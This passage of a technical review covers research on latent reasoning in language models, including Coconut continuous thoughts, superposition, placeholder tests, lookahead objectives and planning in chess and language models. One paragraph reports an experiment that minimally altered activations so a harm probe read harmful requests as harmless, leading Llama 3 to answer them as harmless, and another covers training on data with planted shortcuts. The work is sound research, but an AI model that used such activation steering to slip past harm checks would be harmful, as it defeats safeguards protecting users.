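Their own control experiments also weaken the case for search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProsQA and on the math problems in GSM8K:

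| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Immediate answer | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |

Gradually removing the written steps produces nearly all of the gain on ProsQA, whether or not the model uses continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, models with continuous thoughts score ten points higher than models with pause tokens. The added serial depth is a likely reason, since GSM8K problems involve chains of calculations.

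### Many branches in one vector

A single vector can hold many branches in principle. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove this for the problem of finding which of two points is reachable from a starting point. Let $V_c$ be the set of points within $c$ links of the start, and let $u_v$ be the vector for point $v$. They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after $c$ steps is

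$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

Suppose A links to B and C, and C links to D. The thought starts as A, then becomes $(A+B+C)/\sqrt{3}$, then $(A+B+C+D)/2$. The first layer stores the two ends of each link at that link's position in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at one of its points and adds the point at the other end. A perceptron then removes terms with small weights and makes the remaining weights equal. At the end, the model checks which of the two candidates is in the sum.

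The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected points. The best known method with written steps takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. The construction also needs long vectors, because each point has its own direction.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps. It was almost always right, while the same network with written reasoning solved about 75% and a 12-layer network with written reasoning solved 83%. The two-layer network started by attending broadly to reachable links, then concentrated on the correct route. When it produced its first thought, links that started at a reachable point received an average attention score of 2.12, and the others received 0.04. By the fourth thought, links on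 the correct route scored 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable links overall.

This pattern comes from the training, which required the network to predict the next point on the correct route after each thought. Early on, it couldn't identify that point, so its best prediction spread probability over all the plausible ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training produces such mixed states.

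### Are the thoughts placeholders?

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut by interfering with its continuous thoughts. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use five continuous thoughts and compared them with models that wrote out their reasoning.

In one test, researchers trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then made the smallest change to the model's activations that lowered the probe's estimate of harm below a set level. If those activations guide the answer, the model should respond to a harmful request as though it were harmless. Llama 3 8B did so for 50% of requests when the researchers altered activations in the written reasoning, and for 5% when they altered those in the thoughts. The difference was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%.

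They also swapped reasoning between exam questions. Llama 3's accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 43.4% when it was given another question's written reasoning, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it was given another question's thoughts. Swapping the thoughts still changed 17.9% of the answers, so the thoughts had some effect on the answers but didn't make them more accurate.

The last test trained Llama 3 on data with planted shortcuts. In one set of multiple-choice questions, about 75% of the correct answers were option C. After Coconut training on this set, the model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data. In another set, each question followed a passage that discussed the correct answer without identifying it as correct. The trained model was nearly always right when the passage was about the correct answer, right 13%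 of the time without a passage, and almost always wrong when the passage was about a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues call the thoughts placeholders because replacing them does little harm and the model can do well by relying on shortcuts. The replacement tests are good evidence that the thoughts are placeholders on exam questions. The shortcut tests are less convincing because they don't include a model that still wrote out its reasoning when trained on the same biased data, which might have learned the same shortcuts. None of these tasks involves searching through branches, so the study doesn't directly test the claim about ProsQA.

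### Taking the thoughts away

Several studies in 2026 did test that claim. The most direct method is to remove the thoughts from a trained model and see whether it still finds the answer:

| Model | Task | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, first study | ProsQA | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, second study | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, second study | GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% |
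| Two layers, trained from scratch, first study | Simplified ProsQA | 94.5% | 13.8% |

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) decoded the thoughts of the fine-tuned GPT-2 and found that the final answer dominated from the beginning. The model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought. In the small network trained from scratch, the decoded thoughts instead favoured the correct next step and gave some probability to its wrong neighbours, as the theory predicts.

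The drop to 13.8% probably exaggerates how much information those thoughts hold. A guess between two candidates would be right half the time, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted the network's ability to answer at all. Width mattered too. At about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer network scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a narrow 12-layer network scored 72.4% and 70.0%. This is consistent with a sum of many vectors needing many dimensions.

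In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), the second study in the table, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues repeated the decoding that had suggested breadth-first search. They found the same pattern in a model that had only pause tokens but went through the same training stages. When they kept the continuous thoughts but mixed up the stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore depends more on the order of training than on feeding states back in.

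They also ran the model on an altered question and restored some of the activations from the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the activations at the thoughts recovered none of the original behaviour, while restoring those at the question's positions recovered most of it. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had a strong effect. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, likewise found that erasing a single thought changed more answers to arithmetic questions than to commonsense ones.

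Arithmetic is therefore a better place to look for several branches, and Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, did so with an improved version of Coconut. They let the model reason in hidden steps for a while, then had it finish in words 100 times with random choices:

| Steps before the random choices | Different next steps: hidden / written | At least one of 100 answers right: hidden / written | Most common answer right: hidden / written |
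|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 82.3% / 62.2% | 44.2% / 44.1% |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 75.7% / 48.3% | 40.0% / 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 69.1% / 44.1% | 39.4% / 43.6% |

Hidden steps keep more possibilities open than written ones, but the model doesn't pick out the right possibility any better with them. The set of explored possibilities also eventually shrinks, whereas in breadth-first search it should keep growing. A vague state would also produce many different continuations, so variety alone is weak evidence that the model is comparing alternatives.

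ProsQA may have been too easy for a pretrained model. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) used random trees with 20 points in each component. Coconut reached 97.6% or 99.9% on this task, depending on when training moved to the next stage. A model with a similar curriculum but no thoughts stayed at 49.0%. Some hidden computation is clearly necessary for this task, but the model could be either searching or following a route link by link.

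### Training hidden steps on the future

Coconut's objective leaves the content of the thoughts open. *Thinking into the Future* trains each hidden step to predict a particular later token. Before writing token $x_{i+1}$, the model feeds its last hidden state back in $\tau$ times, which gives states $z_{i,1}, \ldots, z_{i,\tau}$. Training adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = -\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(z_{i,j} \to x_{i+j})$$

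to the usual objective, where $S$ is the set of positions at which the model pauses. The first state has to predict the next token, the second state the token after that, and so on. All the states can attend to each other, so a later prediction can change an earlier one. The model then writes only the next token, which it reads from the first state.

Sudoku shows why looking ahead could help. Suppose the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, and another cell further along the row can only hold 3. The first cell must therefore be 1, but a model has to guess unless it works out the later 3 before filling in the first cell.

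The paper trained two-layer transformers from scratch and gave the pause-token models as many added positions as the lookahead models:

| Task | Lookahead | Pause tokens | No extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 93.5% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 35.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ProsQA | 91.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Mazes | 21.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

The maze result means little, because the gap between lookahead and pause tokens is only four mazes in a test set of about 200. The gap on 9 × 9 Sudoku is much larger, but the comparison with pause tokens is not entirely fair, because the lookahead model also has more serial depth.

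A stricter control feeds the state back the same number of times but sets a training target only for the last state. It has the same positions, passes and weights as the model trained with future targets. If extra steps helped only by adding capacity, the two should do equally well. On both sizes of Sudoku, the control beat the model with no extra steps, but the model with future targets did better still, so capacity explains only part of the gain.

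Future targets might also help simply by giving the network more feedback in training. The paper tested this with a model that learned to predict several later tokens at once but took no hidden steps when answering. Its gains levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while the lookahead model kept improving. Depth alone was not enough either, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer scored 80.0% on the small Sudoku puzzles.

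Even so, the targets might work mainly as hints, like those London and Kanade used for parity, a task with no future to predict. Two further results suggest that the lookahead model uses its later predictions. Accuracy was lower when later states could not send information back to earlier ones, and the first state's prediction became more certain as the model added steps. Nobody has yet changed the predicted digit for a later cell to see whether the model then writes a different digit in the first cell. Sudoku also has a single fixed solution, so predicting later cells is a form of iterative refinement as well as lookahead.

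The method barely helped existing language models. Qwen2.5-0.5B did no better on Sudoku after finetuning with it, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 46.3% to 47.0%. The paper suggests that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead to some extent. Finetuning may also be too brief to teach a model to use the new steps, as Goyal and colleagues suggested for pause tokens.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

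The best evidence of lookahead without extra steps comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, as it chose a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board. They selected puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves, and report three kinds of evidence:

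- Patching the square where a later move in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its first move.
- Blocking a single attention connection between squares involved in the line made the correct first move much less likely.
- A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network favoured one line.

The patching matters most because it links information about a later move to the present choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so this is evidence of lookahead but not of search. They also chose positions where lookahead was likely to help, and chess may encourage lookahead more than other tasks do.

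Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. Both findings depended heavily on the board position.

A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", meaning it favours the right move partway through its layers but not at the end. The paper concludes that lookahead still works on these puzzles but learned preferences override it.

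### Preparing for later words

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* tested for pre-caching by training some language models "myopically", which optimizes the computation at each position only for predicting the next word, not for helping later positions. If ordinary models relied heavily on pre-caching, myopic training should make them much worse. The difference was small for models the size of GPT-2, which suggests that most useful information about later words is a by-product of predicting the next word. The difference was larger in bigger models.

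Rofin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 2, that the information it holds about later words is largely a by-product of learning to predict the next one. They trained a linear layer to predict words up to five positions ahead and checked which of the model's features it relied on. The features that owed most to pre-caching contributed less than those the model had learned for predicting the next word. This result is an average over ordinary text, so the model could still plan where a text requires it.

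Lookahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal states share with the tokens it will write later. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the link was mostly limited to the next few tokens. For routes through a graph, it remained strong further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next token. These measurements show only correlation.

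Rhyming verse allows a stronger test, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of that second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Changing the model's representation of the later word changed the words before it, which meets the definition of lookahead.

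The model did this without pause tokens or repeated layers, and Leela's network looks ahead in a single pass through its layers. But GPT-2 with Coconut can take six extra passes on a ProsQA question and gain almost nothing from them. Extra steps and lookahead can therefore each occur without the other. Whether a network uses its extra steps to look ahead, as the Sokoban network does, depends on its training.
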